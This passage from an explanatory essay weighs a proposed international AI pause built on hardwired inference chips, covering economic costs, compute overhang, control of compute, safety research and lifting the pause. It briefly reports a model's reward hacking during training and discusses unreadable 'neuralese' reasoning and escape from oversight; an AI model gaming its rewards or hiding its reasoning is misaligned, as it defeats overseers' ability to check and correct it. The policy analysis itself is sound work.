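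Demand for inference-only chips would offset more of the loss, though the money would go to different companies. TSMC could keep its factories busy for years making replacements for existing chips. SK Hynix would gain little from a design like the HC1, which needs no high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia has no hardwired product to sell. Better efficiency would also shrink the market, since customers need fewer chips when each one serves many times as many users.

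Timing is the bigger obstacle, because a halt to production of training chips could start within weeks of an agreement, but nobody has yet sold a hardwired chip for a frontier model. Governments could avoid much of the shock by phasing in the halt as replacements became available, but the stock of chips that can train models would keep growing in the meantime.

Buyers would also have to believe that the pause will last, since a better model would make their hardwired chips obsolete. A company that expected the pause to end in a year would rather get more use out of its old GPUs. So the new market meant to protect the economy depends on a long pause, and a longer pause would increase the other costs.

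Krueger could most easily keep his promise if a pause were phased in, with the leading models approved and the replacements ready. The immediate halt he asks for would be much riskier.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

A pause that stopped training but let companies keep buying chips could end with a leap in capability. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier models. If their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, developers would end a three-year pause with about 16 times as much as they had at the start.

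Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, a detailed plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios for advanced AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A as an ambitious international effort to control when AI reaches each level of capability. The United States and China would stop improving AI software from about 2030 but would keep building compute. Forethought compares this growing stock of compute to dry tinder piling up in a city with a fire outside it.

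The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, every tenfold increase in compute would make one about five times as fast. Compute under the plan grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take:

- in 2033, 365 days ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days
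- in 2040, 365 days ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 14 hours

Plan A tries to prevent this with the threat that if either country caught the other cheating, it would destroy the other's data centers. Almost all American data centers would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China's would be in Canada, within American reach. Chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival power.

Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat to bomb a cheating country's data centers. If the United States cheated and China bombed its data centers, the United States would bomb China's in return. China would certainly suffer enormous economic damage, while the Americans might already have copied their best model elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start the destruction, but under Plan A a country would have to start it, and quickly, since a delay of a few days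 could be fatal.

The best reply is that more compute could make AI safer. Developers with plenty of it can use large models that write out their reasoning in words people can follow. Developers short of compute might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can read. Forethought accepts that this is a big advantage and is unsure which approach is safer. It still leans toward banning new compute and chip factories while software improves slowly, partly because governments could switch to building hardware later, while switching the other way would mean destroying valuable data centers.

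Krueger's plan avoids most of the dry tinder problem, because the stock of chips that can train AI would stop growing and then shrink as hardwired chips replaced them. If the pause ended after governments had removed all 50 million, factories making 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter would need more than a year to rebuild the stock. That would be enough time to notice trouble, whereas 15 days would not.

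He doesn't escape it entirely, because researchers would still find better algorithms during the pause. At the slow end of the estimates cited earlier, algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year. At that rate, three years of research would make the old chips 27 times as effective. Under a pause that also let compute grow, the factor would be about 430. Chipmakers would also keep improving their methods on phones and hardwired chips, so the first new training chips would be better than the last old ones.

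How serious this is depends on whether researchers can make much progress without large training runs. If most new ideas fail at scale, few working ideas would accumulate during a pause. If small experiments are enough, governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. The number of old training chips still in use when the pause ended would matter just as much.

### Who would control the world's compute?

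Any government that could enforce a worldwide halt would have great power over a resource that science, business and the press increasingly need. Critics call such control draconian and reject the usual comparison with uranium, which has few uses besides bombs and electricity. A government can guard uranium without tracking who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose tools, and nobody has found a reliable way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy.

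The worst case is a permanent dictatorship. A ruler who decides which computers may run could cut off opponents and keep the best AI for the police. Critics think this risk is higher while many democracies are weakening, and that it could exceed the risk the controls are meant to prevent.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends Plan A in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan requires chip factories, buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections. The United States regulates Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Makers and pharmacies register, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 and the rules have not produced a police state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and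 they belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to regulate.

Alexander also answers the fear that governments would seize people's laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do in secret. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, Plan A might require a cap or redesigned chips. He concedes that the plan would end one freedom, because from 2030 companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anybody can download and run.

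His comparison fits Plan A better than Krueger's plan, because pharmacies still sell Xanax, while Krueger would end production of general AI chips. A closer match to Krueger's plan would be a law that withdrew a drug and let patients have only an approved substitute. A university that wanted to train its own small model on modern hardware would need permission, and might not get it under a strict version of the plan.

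But Krueger has an answer to the uranium argument that Plan A lacks. The owner of a hardwired chip can't use it to train a model, so nobody would need to watch her to make sure she isn't. Critics say AI chips lack a separation between permitted and forbidden uses. Hardwiring provides one, at least for training, by removing the general usefulness that made the chips hard to control.

The people who approve models would hold the remaining power. They could favor one company or reject a model that answers questions about a massacre the government denies. Plan A tries to spread power by making companies publish their algorithms. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could pass the ban on open models but drop the requirement to publish algorithms.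 An approval list for hardwired chips would carry the same risk.

A pause would also need more surveillance if it started after AI systems became catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* would allow inference on existing systems without special checks, on the grounds that they are not that dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems did exist, inference would need monitoring too, even in small clusters.

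The outcome depends heavily on how governments write the rules, including whether courts can overrule the approvers, whether several countries can each approve models, and how many general chips any one government keeps. The comparison with medicine is most persuasive if inspections stay at factories and data centers, and it fails if enforcement reaches ordinary users.

### Can safety research continue on fixed chips?

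A pause should give researchers time to learn how to control AI, but some of that work requires training models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview in February after finding reward hacking, in which the model earned rewards through flaws in the scoring rather than by doing its tasks. Two months later the company froze its reinforcement learning environments. Fixed chips would rule out the next step, testing whether a different training method prevents the problem.

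*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to see how much this matters. In its mathematical model, a developer wants to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling without falling behind a rival. During a pause the hazard falls as research adds protection:

hazard after v months = w · e^(−m·v)

Here w is the hazard when the pause starts and m is the rate at which research adds protection. In one example, an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months for researchers to learn enough to resume development safely, but the lead over the rival is only 12 months. The time needed is inversely proportional to m, so if fixed chips made safety research half as productive, it would rise to 71 months.

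An international pause would remove the 12-month limit as long as it held. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 conversation about whether to pause, antra, a contributor at the AI group Anima Labs, predicts that a halt to new training could last no more than three or four years before somebody cheated. That would be just enough time for 35.5 months of research but far too little for 71. But the prediction is a personal judgement about politics, and the 35.5-month figure comes from one set of assumptions.

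In another example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, with a hazard ceiling of 0.15 a month, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. After that, the hazard has already passed the ceiling. A pause that starts earlier can't gain enough protection before the lead runs out, presumably because researchers learn more from stronger models. This is awkward for Krueger, who wants to stop immediately. But in practice, nobody could identify a ten-week window in advance, and a government that aimed for it could easily miss it.

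The best reply is that researchers are far from understanding the models they already have, and developers keep replacing those models before anyone can study them properly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that the world is more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If so, ten years of an imperfect research program may achieve more than two years of a better one.

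Safety research would need a supervised reserve of general chips, which might be dangerously large. At 5 percent of the stock, the share that *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, the reserve would contain 2.5 million chips, 50 times the hidden stock that Krueger's figure allows. It could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days, so whoever ran it could break the pause before most people found out.

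A trial before any pause could answer part of this question. Safety teams could work for a year with only finished models and a few thousand general chips, and find out how much of their work they had to drop. Without building much stronger models, it is harder to test whether lessons from today's models apply to them.

### Would anyone ever lift it?

An indefinite pause could last long after the danger had passed. In the Anima Labs conversation, antra expects politics to make lifting a pause "virtually impossible". People who foresee this would have more reason to cheat early, because they would gain nothing by waiting. Amodei wrote on 30 November, in a passage Lifland quotes, that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI has great benefits and can be built safely.

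Some past moratoriums were temporary, and others became permanent. Biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974 and resumed within about a year, after agreeing on safety rules. Germany suspended its older nuclear plants for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and never restarted them. The biologists could design laboratories to deal with a precise worry. With AI, the worry is that a model might hide its intentions even under close examination, so requiring proof of safety could keep the pause in place forever.

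A hardwired pause would create its own supporters, because companies that had spent billions on chips with a permanent model inside would lose money as soon as a better model became legal. They could tell politicians that the new models were unsafe, and it would be hard to know whether they were right.

Delay could cost many lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a one-year pause would save more lives than it cost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

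30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

A ten-year pause would need to reduce the risk by almost 4 percentage points. Someone like Krueger, who thinks the risk is large, would find that easy to accept, but someone who puts the whole risk at 1 percent would accept a short pause at most. The threshold would be lower if the models of late 2026 can find many of the cures, since those models would stay available during a pause. It would be lower still for anyone who also counts future generations.

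A pause plan can address the fear of a permanent ban by tying the end of the pause to evidence. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers stop when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, share their findings with one another, add safeguards, and resume once they meet set safety thresholds. *The Law of Stop* notes that OpenAI's own framework would halt development at the highest level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The pause advocate in the Anima Labs conversation suggested working out a schedule in advance, with slowdowns from 2028 and a gradual return to the frontier between 2035 and 2040.

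A condition like this would suit many of the 30 percent of Americans who want companies to stop until safety can be evaluated. Krueger could accept it too, since an indefinite pause need not be permanent. The hard part is choosing a test that AI companies can't game and that doesn't demand certainty. Countries would also have to agree on the test before the pause began, because afterwards each would know whether its own models were likely to pass.

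The rule for what happens if Washington and Beijing disagree may matter more than the test for lifting the pause. If both had to agree to lift it, either could keep it in place forever. If it expired unless both renewed it every three years, either could end it, even while the danger remained. A government should prefer the first rule if it fears extinction more than delay, and the second if it is more worried about losing a century of medical progress.
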